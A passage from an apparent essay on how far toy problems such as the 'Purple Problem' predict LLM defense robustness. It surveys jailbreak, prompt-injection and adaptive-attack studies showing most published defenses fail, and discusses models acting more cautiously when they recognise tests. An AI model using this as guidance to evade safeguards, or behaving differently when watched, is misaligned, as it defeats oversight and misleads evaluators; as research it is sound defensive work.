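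The Purple Problem contains both Galilean and minimalist idealizations. Its use of small models is Galilean, since testing larger ones would cost more but give better evidence. Its perfectly clear definition of unsafe output is minimalist, because Kim and colleagues chose it to separate bad definitions from bad enforcement, and a vaguer, more realistic definition would mix the two up again.

### Can anyone put the details back?

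Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, object that scientists can't simply reverse their simplifications. Modelers often didn't start from a full description of the real system, so they have nothing to go back to. (Sugden made a similar point about Schelling's checkerboard, which no one could produce by removing features from Norwich.) Making a model more realistic is new work, which Knuuttila and Morgan divide into four kinds:

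- Recomposing adds causes that the model left out, which may change how the existing ones act.
- Reformulating changes the model's mathematics, although the model may fall apart without the old form.
- Concretizing gives an abstract concept definite content. Health economists did this when they turned "utility" into years of life adjusted for quality.
- Situating fits a model to one particular use. Programs against poverty, for example, may succeed where researchers first tested them and then fail somewhere else.

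Anyone who tries to make the Purple Problem more realistic by replacing the forbidden word with real harm has to define harm, choose a judge and accept the judge's mistakes. Each of these could change the result for reasons unrelated to the defense.

Peruzzi and Cevolani (2021), in *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling*, reply that economists do correct their models and benefit from doing so. Their case study starts from Bertrand's model of competition, in which firms sell identical products and compete on price. If there are two firms and either could supply every customer, each keeps undercutting the other until the price only just covers costs. One realistic change, limiting each firm to supplying half of the customers, reverses this prediction, because neither firm then gains much by undercutting and both can charge more.

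Luo and Chua think the critics have set an impossible standard. Nobody has a complete description of any real system, so the corrected model only has to be more realistic in the respects that matter. A stick figure is good enough for studying how people swing their arms and legs but useless for studying facial expressions. The more realistic model can also be of a different type. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that this was the only reason they contained singularities, where gravity becomes infinite. The equations were too hard to solve without assuming symmetry, so Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used different mathematics to prove that singularities arise under much more general conditions.

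Each realistic feature added to a toy problem creates a new experiment with its own flaws. But a developer only needs to know whether one prediction still holds, and that doesn't require a complete model of a frontier system.

Some added features can only help the attacker or only help the defender. If an attacker gains new options and keeps the old ones, a defense that failed before will still fail, but one that held may now fail too. An extra filter that only blocks responses can't make a given attack more successful. Changing the model itself could help either side, so researchers have to test the effect.

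### People with a chat window

In 2024, most tests of defenses used automated attacks that sent a single message, although real users can keep a conversation going. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced testers attack four defenses through a chat window. All four were modified versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result.

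The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. In the third column, a request counts as answered if any of the automated attacks worked on it.

| Defense | Best automated attack | Any automated attack | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| CYGNET | 0 | 0 | 70.4 |

Successful human attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defense, although the automated results alone would have suggested that LAT or CYGNET had nearly solved the problem.

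The increase wasn't guaranteed, because two of the six automated attacks used the model's weights, while the testers could only type messages and adjust how random the replies were. However, Li and colleagues changed several things at once, so their experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The attackers were people, could send many messages, and could pass a request to a colleague. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated figures.

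The defenses' ranking changed less than their scores. RR, LAT and DERTA ranked in the same order under both kinds of attack. CYGNET fell from first place to second, but that comparison is less reliable because its scores against automated attacks came from its developers' own tests.

A separate test of unlearning had a similar result. Human testers with no time limit recovered the answers to 51.2% of 43 questions about hazardous biology from a model that was supposed to have unlearned those answers, while six automated attacks combined recovered 25.6%.

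These experiments made the attacker more realistic but not the defender. Li and colleagues deliberately left out extra safeguards such as the output filters that developers now use on frontier systems. So their results are good evidence against trusting these four defenses alone, but a poor estimate of how often attackers would break a deployed system that combines several defenses.

### A model 1,500 times larger

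In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size alone protects a model. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. In the main attack, a program optimized ten tokens and added them to the end of the text.

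The effect of model size depended on the task. When Pythia models judged whether movie reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to judge whether one word was longer than another, size made no apparent difference.

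These classifiers had no safety training. Adversarial training helped at every size, and on several tasks five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness.

Model size also affected how well adversarial training generalized. After training Pythia models against an attacker's text at the end of a prompt, Howe and colleagues moved that text to 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their protection and smaller ones kept less, so a test on a small model can underestimate how well adversarial training would work on a larger one. But the training didn't reliably protect models of any size when the text came at the very beginning.

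They also compared what the two sides have to spend. Let $C_D$ be the compute a defender spends on adversarial training and $C_A$ the compute an attacker then needs for a 2% success rate. For a model of fixed size, the results roughly followed

$$C_A \propto C_D^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute an attacker needs. Larger models started from a better position, however, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. Extending the trend from models with 12 billion parameters to frontier systems is a long extrapolation.

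More recent evidence also suggests that model size has a limited effect. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on HarmBench. The larger models took more resources to attack but weren't correspondingly harder to jailbreak, and the benefit of size varied by type of attack. Someone who has tested a defense only on a small model can't assume that a larger model will do better or worse.

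### Thinking before answering

The models in the Purple Problem answered immediately, whereas many current models reason first. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied how reasoning affects robustness to attacks in OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer but didn't train them against the attacks.

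The experiments mostly used toy problems to avoid disputes about what counts as harmful. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while an attacker tried to make it answer 42. The attacker controlled a marked part of the prompt that the model was told to ignore. For many types of attack, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer.

The result only partly carried over to harmful requests, which brought back the ambiguity that the toy problem left out. Longer reasoning helped almost steadily against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. But it made little difference against an AI attacker that could revise its prompts, because the attacker soon found a version of the request that the model could answer without clearly breaking a rule. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the scoring and the model's rules, not to a lack of robustness.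 They may be right, but a developer with ambiguous rules still has the problem.

The benefit against human attackers was somewhere in between. Forty testers attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning settings and 22.6 at the highest, but the middle three hardly differed.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* and found the same split. When they raised the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of instructions planted in a document, up from about 35%. More reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them whatever the limit.

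They then dropped another assumption, that the attacker sees only the final answer. Some developers show users the model's reasoning, and every extra token is another chance to reveal something. If each token has a probability $p$ of doing so, the chance that $L$ tokens reveal something at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^L.$$

When $p$ is one in 10,000, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, longer reasoning made results worse by this measure. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%.

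That measure counts a failure anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer is fine. How much this matters depends on the threat model. An attacker who wants to control what the model finally does gains little from a failure that appears only in its reasoning, but one who wants to steal a password can use it whether it appears in the reasoning or the answer.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary prose

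Many input checks rely on properties of machine-made gibberish. It is improbable, usually sits at the end of the prompt, and often stops working if someone changes a few characters. Jailbreaks that people write needn't have any of these properties.

In their August 2026 audit, *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested six published defenses against attacks written in fluent prose. They collected 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense assumed and what results they expected if that assumption was false. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, averaged over the models, for the five defenses they tested on single messages.

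| Defense | What it relies on | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM | Random changes to characters break the attack | 15.2 |
| Erase-and-Check | Deleting the end of the prompt exposes the harmful request | 13.2 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking words and filling them back in removes the attack | 10.7 |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewording the prompt breaks the attack | 16.0 |
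| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | 11.5 |

In its original tests, SmoothLLM reduced the success of gibberish attacks to below 1%. In this test, no defense, including SmoothLLM, gave consistent protection, and the perplexity check flagged no prompts in 3,000 trials. The test was static and the attackers didn't know which defense they faced, so adaptive attacks would do at least as well.

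The averages do not show how much the models differed. With no defense, four of the six models refused all 100 jailbreaks, while Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56. Replacing either of those two with one of the other four would have helped more than adding any of these defenses.

Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defenses can make a model less safe, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Jailbreaks succeeded more often with a defense than without one in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defense. Five of those increases came from Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter, which in their published form only block prompts and so can't make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. Chance or details of the setup probably explain those five. SmoothLLM does alter prompts, and with it the success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. Chance alone would produce a difference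 that large about 3% of the time, so finding one among 30 comparisons isn't very surprising.

The sixth defense was a monitor that checked a conversation after every message. The test split harmful requests over four messages. DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3.1 had both refused every single-message attack, but DeepSeek-R1 failed in 75.7% of these conversations and OLMo 3.1 in 5%. The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the other conversations. No human tester was adapting to the model's replies, which suggests that extra messages help an attacker even without the skill of the people in Li and colleagues' experiment. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the requests also differed.

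### Two changes at once

Adding features one at a time gives the right answer only if their effects are additive. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of effects that aren't. Its experiments used models that answer questions about pictures. An attacker altered a picture step by step until the model gave a wrong answer, chosen by the attacker, about an object's shape, color or texture.

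The two defenses were adversarial training and a reminder in the prompt. The reminder repeated a correct description of the object five times and told the model to trust that description over the picture. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed.

| Model | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Extensive adversarial training | 25.4 | 63.2 |

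The reminder alone added 1.2 steps and the training alone added 19.2. If the effects simply added up, both together would have required 26.6 steps, but the attacker needed 63.2. The difference is the interaction between the two features:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{training}) - f(\text{reminder}) + f(\text{neither}) = 36.6.$$

McDonald and colleagues explain that a reminder helps only if the model can still follow instructions when it sees an altered picture, and that adversarial training gives it that ability. Someone who tested the reminder only on the model without adversarial training would reasonably have concluded that it was almost useless.

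An interaction can reverse the direction of an effect. In another of their experiments, an instruction to ignore any text in the picture made the ordinary model easier to attack and the adversarially trained one harder to attack. Wu and colleagues also found a reversal, with longer reasoning helping against planted instructions when the reasoning was hidden and hurting when it was visible.

Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, makes a related criticism of how philosophers justify idealized models. Many philosophers assume that a model's accurate and inaccurate parts contribute separately, so the inaccurate parts are harmless if they distort only what is irrelevant. Rice argues that models generally don't divide this way.

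Thorough testing therefore takes many experiments. With six realistic features that can each be present or absent, adding them one at a time to the toy problem takes seven experiments, including the original. Testing every combination takes $2^6 = 64$. Researchers can run fewer by looking for pairs in which one feature supplies something the other needs, as with training and the reminder, and testing the features in each pair together.

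### Abilities that small models lack

Some features exist only in more capable models, so researchers can't add them to a small one, and this can make the small model look safer than a large one. In some of the arithmetic tests by Zaremba and colleagues, attacks failed when the model reasoned very little, apparently because it couldn't work out the answer the attacker wanted. The attacks began to work when the model reasoned somewhat more, then failed again when it reasoned much more. Howe and colleagues note that attacks that fill a long prompt with examples often work better on larger models.

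A capable model may also recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being evaluated (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card", November 2026).

If a model is also more careful when it recognizes a test, its score will be too high. Suppose it refuses 95% of jailbreaks when it recognizes a test and 70% when it doesn't, and that it recognizes 60% of the test prompts. The tester will measure a defense success rate of

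$$0.6 \times 95\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 85\%,$$

but real attackers will face a rate of 70%. The error could also change how defenses rank. Safety training depends on the model's own behavior, so this effect would inflate its score, while a simple filter that only looks for prohibited text would get the same score either way.

A small model that can't recognize a test avoids this error, but it can't be used to measure how large the error would be in a frontier model. Running the toy problem on the frontier model might not help, because few real customers would ask a chatbot thousands of questions designed to make it say "purple", and the model could recognize from this that it is being tested.

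## Does agreement among several toy problems make a result more trustworthy?

Sometimes researchers can't make a toy problem more realistic, because the realistic version costs too much or nobody knows what it would look like. They can still replace one unrealistic assumption with another and see whether the result changes. With the Purple Problem, for example, they could forbid a different word, use another family of small models, or generate the questions with a different program. None of these versions is closer to a frontier system, but if a defense fails in all of them, the failure probably doesn't come from the word, the model family or the questions. Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis, and they have long disagreed about how much it can show.

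### Independent lies

The idea comes from population biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, estimated that a faithful model of a biological community might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would each take a lifetime. Biologists use much simpler models, so they often can't tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models still give similar results, the result is what he called a robust theorem.

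One of his examples was the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with a few distinct environments and from another with a continuous range. Both models ignored genetics, so he added a third with one gene that had two variants, and it also supported the claim.

Levins also described two models whose agreement he didn't trust. In the standard equation for a population with limited resources, species that multiply faster have smaller populations on average. A very different model, with many predators and prey and no fixed limit on their numbers, gives the same result. But in both models, a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended this, and it may not be true of real species. Adding outside predators to the simpler model can reverse the result.

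Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, thought that this problem was general. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, sets out the three cases they considered:

- If at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true.
- If all of the models are false, their agreement is no evidence for the result.
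- If nobody knows whether any of the models is true, their agreement is no evidence either.

People want to use robustness analysis on simplified models, but it seems useless there because all such models are false. They may agree because of "something common among the frameworks", as Orzack and Sober put it, and not because of anything in the world. For instance, twenty toy problems could all make disguised requests look harmless if all twenty used language models too small to understand the disguise.

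In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins replied that models aren't true or false as a whole. Each one combines a core $C$, which the modeler hopes is true, with a variable part $V_i$, which is there for convenience. If every combination implies the result $R$, then

$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee \dots \vee V_n) \rightarrow R.$$

If the variable parts cover every possibility, then $C$ implies $R$ by itself. In practice they rarely do, so confidence in $R$ should depend on how wide a range they cover. Levins added that observation is still needed to choose the core and to test what follows from it. He thus answered the logical objection but conceded much of its practical importance, because agreement can show that a result comes from the core without showing that the core is true.

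### A pesticide that helps the pest

Weisberg turned Levins's idea into a procedure with four steps:

1. Look for a result that a varied group of models share.
2. Find the structure common to the models that produces this result. Then state the link as a conditional: other things being equal, if the structure is present, the result will follow.
3. Interpret the mathematics as a claim about real things.
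4. Find out which changes break the link.

His example is a model of predators and prey. If $V$ is the number of prey and $P$ the number of predators, then

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baVP - mP,$$

where $r$ is the growth rate of the prey, $m$ is the death rate of the predators, $a$ is how quickly predators catch prey, and $b$ is how efficiently they turn food into offspring. The average populations are

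$$\hat V = \frac{m}{ab}, \qquad \hat P = \frac{r}{a}.$$

A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$. If each changes by 20%, the average number of predators falls by 20% and the average number of prey rises by 20%. A farmer who sprays an insect pest that has natural predators can therefore end up with more of the pest. Biologists call this the Volterra principle.

The same model predicts that both populations will rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but the cycles die out when crowding slows the growth of the prey. The Volterra principle still holds after that change, and also when there is a limit on how much each predator can eat. Nobody could have told from the original equations alone that the cycles depend on the model's simplifications and the principle largely doesn't.

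Weisberg agrees with Orzack and Sober that the first two steps are only mathematics. Biologists can apply the principle to real animals because they already have evidence, which he calls low-level confirmation, that equations of this kind can describe populations. They also have to check that a particular pair of species has the common structure and that nothing else interferes. Toy problems for LLMs have an advantage over equations because most of them are experiments on real neural networks. But someone who applies their results to a frontier system still has to check that it has the common structure and that nothing else interferes.

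### Melting goods

Economists also often rederive familiar results from slightly different assumptions. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defend the practice by distinguishing three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the causes the model is about. Galilean assumptions set other causes aside, for instance by treating a cost as zero. Tractability assumptions are there only to make the mathematics manageable, and a result that depends on them is probably an artifact.

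Their case study is Paul Krugman's model of why industry concentrates in one region. Krugman had to include transport costs, and for convenience he assumed that part of each shipment is lost on the way, like a melting iceberg. Later economists used linear transport costs and a different formula for consumer preferences. Industry still concentrated under the same conditions: large economies of scale, strong market power and cheap transport. The new assumptions may be no more realistic than the old ones, but they are wrong in different ways, so the agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on either set of errors.

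Krugman's result did change when economists added a cost for shipping farm goods. If that cost was high, industry stayed spread out even when manufactured goods were cheap to transport. The failure revealed that Krugman's model had left out a cause that matters. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, likewise count discovering that a result is not robust as a benefit of the method.

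In *Buyer beware*, Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) argue that robustness analysis is a method of discovery rather than confirmation, and that philosophers have greatly exaggerated its power. They object that some false assumptions always remain unchecked, so the analysis can't establish that the structure the models share is a real cause. They also object that models are rarely independent, since modelers tend to take their assumptions from the same standard set. In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh adds a dilemma about replacing a doubtful assumption. If the replacement is true, robustness analysis was unnecessary, and if it is another idealization, the original worry seems to return.

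Kuorikoski and colleagues answered the 2011 paper in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* (2012). They point out that every model has some false assumptions, so a critic who demands a model without any would have to reject them all. They think confidence should increase gradually as modelers check more assumptions. To treat two false assumptions as independent, they require only that modelers have no reason to expect both to cause the same error. They also accept that agreement is worthless without evidence for the substantial assumptions.

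The first reply is convincing, and it weakens Odenbaugh's dilemma, because replacing one idealization with another is still informative if the two would cause different errors. The worry about a shared toolbox is harder to dismiss, especially for LLM defenses. Researchers in different countries may download the same few open language models, test them on the same list of harmful requests and run the same attack program. Kuorikoski and colleagues suggest that checks by people other than a model's inventors help because those people bring different knowledge and habits, but such checks help less if everyone starts with the same downloaded materials.

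### What a second toy problem adds

An invented example shows how much independence matters. A researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain type of defense is weak in deployed systems, which is odds of 1 to 4. The defense then fails on two toy problems. Each failure is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If $H$ is the hypothesis and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two failures, Bayes' theorem gives

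$$\frac{P(H \mid R_1, R_2)}{P(\neg H \mid R_1, R_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(R_1 \mid H)}{P(R_1 \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(R_2 \mid R_1, H)}{P(R_2 \mid R_1, \neg H)}.$$

If the two toy problems are independent, the odds become $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 3 = \tfrac{9}{4}$, and the probability rises to 69%. Suppose instead that the second toy problem only repeats the first, with the same model and attack and slightly reworded questions. It would then give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true, so its factor is 1. The odds are $\tfrac{1}{4} \times 3 \times 1 = \tfrac{3}{4}$, and the probability stays at the 43% it reached after one toy problem, no matter how many such repetitions are added.

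Most real cases are somewhere in between. Say that the defense fails a toy problem 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 30% of the time if it is false, and that there is a 50% chance that the second toy problem merely repeats the first. The second factor is then

$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.95}{0.65} \approx 1.46,$$

and the probability rises only to 52%. A 50% chance of repetition therefore removes nearly two-thirds of what the second toy problem would have added.

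Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong standard to aim for. His main example began in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown noticed pollen grains moving in water. Brown wondered whether the motion was peculiar to that plant, but the pollen of other plants moved too. He then tried powdered minerals, which also moved, so the cause couldn't be a vital force in living matter. Later experiments changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. By 1913, when the physicist Jean Perrin reviewed the evidence, the best remaining explanation was invisible motion within the liquid.

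These experiments were far from independent. Two that differ only in the type of pollen, for example, share almost every possible source of error. The experiments were useful because each one ruled out a rival explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a new test adds support when the favored hypothesis predicts that the result will recur and a rival predicts that it won't.

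The difference can be large. Suppose that after one toy problem, the researcher gives a probability of 43% to the hypothesis that the defense is weak in models of any size, 37% to the rival explanation that it is weak only in small ones, and 20% to everything else. She then repeats the experiment with a large model and changes nothing else. The defense is sure to fail again if the hypothesis is true and sure to hold if the rival is true. If neither is true, it has a 50% chance of failing. When it fails, the probability of the hypothesis rises to

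$$\frac{0.43}{0.43 + 0 + 0.10} \approx 81\%.$$

If she had instead changed the forbidden word, the questions and the attack but kept the small model, both explanations would have predicted another failure. The probability would have risen only to $0.43 / (0.43 + 0.37 + 0.10)$, or about 48%. An experiment nearly identical to the first can therefore be much more informative than one that looks completely different. Before building a second toy problem, researchers should ask which rival explanation it could rule out.

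Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits when applied to models instead of experiments. Toy problems for LLMs are partly both, since they are experiments on real networks used as models of other networks.

### Thirty-four defenses

The finding that static tests overstate how well defenses work has more support from separate tests than most results in this field. Part of it is true by definition, since a defense's success rate against any one set of attacks is only an upper bound on its strength. Experiments can show how large the gap is and how often it is large. Three reviews have examined this by attacking a total of 34 published defenses.

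In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defenses for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. Most attacks on such classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defenses obscured the gradient without removing the underlying weakness, and Athalye and colleagues found ways around all seven. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), six of the seven classified between 0% and 9% of attacked images correctly. The other classified 55% correctly, but only because imperfections in practice made the theoretically best attack fail.

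Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that survived. It has continued to hold up in adaptive tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it scales poorly to larger models and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen more defenses from ICLR and two other major conferences. By then, researchers knew they should test defenses adaptively, and the inventors of all thirteen had tried to, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented every one.

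In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve language model defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Some of the defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. For each defense, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work. One type trained a language model to write better attacks through trial and error, and another repeatedly altered prompts and selected the promising ones. The table shows the success rate of the strongest automated attack they reported.

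| Type of defense | Defense | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | Over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Over 90% |
| | Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
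| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

Some of these defenses did well against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents. Attack success was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company relying on those figures would have expected to stop at least 98% of attacks but would have stopped fewer than 5% of adaptive ones.

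In Weisberg's terms, the robust theorem might be that, other things being equal, a defense's static score will be far too high if developers tune the defense against known attacks and then leave it unchanged while an attacker looks for new ones.

### One group of attackers?

The three reviews are not independent. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three, and Florian Tramèr is an author of two. The 2025 paper also cites the earlier two as grounds for expecting the same pattern. A skeptic could reasonably treat them as a single result from one research group.

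However, the overlap doesn't seem to come from a group that attacks only its rivals' work. David Wagner, an author of the 2018 review, helped create StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which the 2025 review broke. Chawin Sitawarin, a main contributor to the 2025 review, also helped create StruQ. Even people who knew a lot about adaptive attacks had built defenses that couldn't withstand them.

Schupbach's question is more useful here than asking whether the reviews are independent. After 2018, someone could have blamed the failures on a single mistake, obscured gradients, that other defenses might avoid. The 2020 review makes this unlikely, since Tramèr and colleagues report that no single attack strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses. Someone could still have blamed the fact that an attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. Text doesn't allow such tiny changes. Nasr and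 colleagues also consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and got most of their results with other methods, but the defenses still failed.

Another rival explanation is that these attackers are unusually skilled. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, who produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded on every case. This shows that attackers other than Carlini and Tramèr can succeed, though not that an average attacker would.

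Other teams have found similar gaps. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel et al., 2022) reports that defenses that add random noise to a network often seem robust mainly because they obscure the gradient. Adaptive attacks on the Purple Problem and human testers using multi-turn conversations also exposed such gaps.

Errors in scoring are also an unlikely explanation for the 2025 results, because Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand.

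Selective choice of defenses is harder to rule out. The 2018 review is the most reassuring here because it covered a conference's accepted defenses, including two that its attacks didn't break. Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a wide range of techniques, which helps show that many kinds of defense can fail but not how many do. Researchers also have less reason to publish a failed attack than a successful one. If a team attacked 24 defenses, broke half and wrote only about those, readers would see a success rate of 100%. Across the three reviews, attacks circumvented 32 of 34 defenses, but that doesn't mean 94% of all defenses would fail.

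The reviews also don't all test the same claim. The defenses in the 2020 review had already been tested against adaptive attacks, but those attacks were too weak. That review therefore supports the broader conclusion that inventors tend to overrate their own defenses even when they try not to, and it is weaker evidence about static tests in particular. In the 2025 review, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were aimed mainly at jailbreaks. The other ten dealt with prompt injection, which may be harder to stop because the planted instructions can look like an ordinary part of the user's task.

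The three reviews also didn't let the defender respond during the attack, so their agreement can't show whether their results would hold if the defender could. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard that would be. When they attacked the detectors, the search program received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone attacking a commercial chatbot usually doesn't get. Anthropic's filters had only a few serious breaches in hundreds of thousands of attempts to get around them, which suggests that the gap can be much smaller for some deployed systems.

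Nasr and colleagues did vary how much the attacker knows. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task to detect planted instructions. An attack that used no knowledge of this method succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one that used full knowledge. Keeping the design secret would have helped only a little. By Schupbach's standard, an experiment that limited the attacker's attempts and let the defender update between them would now add more than another set of attacks on unchanging defenses.

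## How could the predictive power of a toy problem be measured?

Researchers can test whether a toy problem is informative by using it to predict which defenses will hold in a stronger system, attacking the same defenses there, and counting how many predictions were right. Such studies are rare for LLM defenses, but several experiments provide partial evidence.

### Two kinds of validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what its name says it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes this as having "measures that represent what matters to the phenomenon." A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast an outcome of interest. For example, a written driving test has construct validity if it measures knowledge of the rules of the road, and predictive validity if people with higher scores later have fewer accidents.

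A test can measure one thing well without predicting another, and it can predict something it doesn't measure. The Purple Problem is an excellent measure of whether a defense can keep a model from writing one word, but that doesn't make it a good predictor of anything else. Children's height doesn't measure reading ability, but it does predict it, because older children are taller and read better. The prediction stops working among children of the same age. A toy problem could have the same fault if newer defenses did better on nearly everything. It would seem to predict well across ten years of defenses but be useless for choosing between two from the same month.

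Construct validity can fail in ways that are hard to notice. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of these, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias with questions about ambiguous situations. For example, a model is told only that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. The models' accuracy ranking on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

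Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out. Without these, it is hard to tell whether one model really did better than another on the benchmark, let alone whether it would do better elsewhere.

### A study that would measure prediction

To measure the predictive validity of a toy problem for defenses, researchers could proceed like this:

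1. Choose the defenses by a rule fixed in advance, such as every jailbreak defense accepted at a certain conference.
2. Define "works". For instance, a defense might have to stop 95% of attempts by a skilled team with 100 hours to spend, while the model stays useful.
3. Test every defense on the toy problem, then publish a predicted verdict and ranking.
4. Install every defense on the same stronger system, including the ones that failed the toy problem.
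5. Give adaptive attackers equal time on each defense, without telling them the toy scores.
6. Compare the verdicts and rankings with the predictions.

The fourth step is needed because a second test of only the defenses that passed the toy problem can't show how many good ones failed it. People would be most tempted to skip this step, since attacking a defense that has already failed looks like a waste of money. The attackers shouldn't know the toy scores, because they might give up sooner on a defense they expect to hold. The final judge should be different from any model the defenses use, to avoid the circular scores described earlier.

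The researchers should also attack the stronger system with no defense installed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injection on several models. Its initial fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 even with no defense, so every defense looked nearly perfect on that model.

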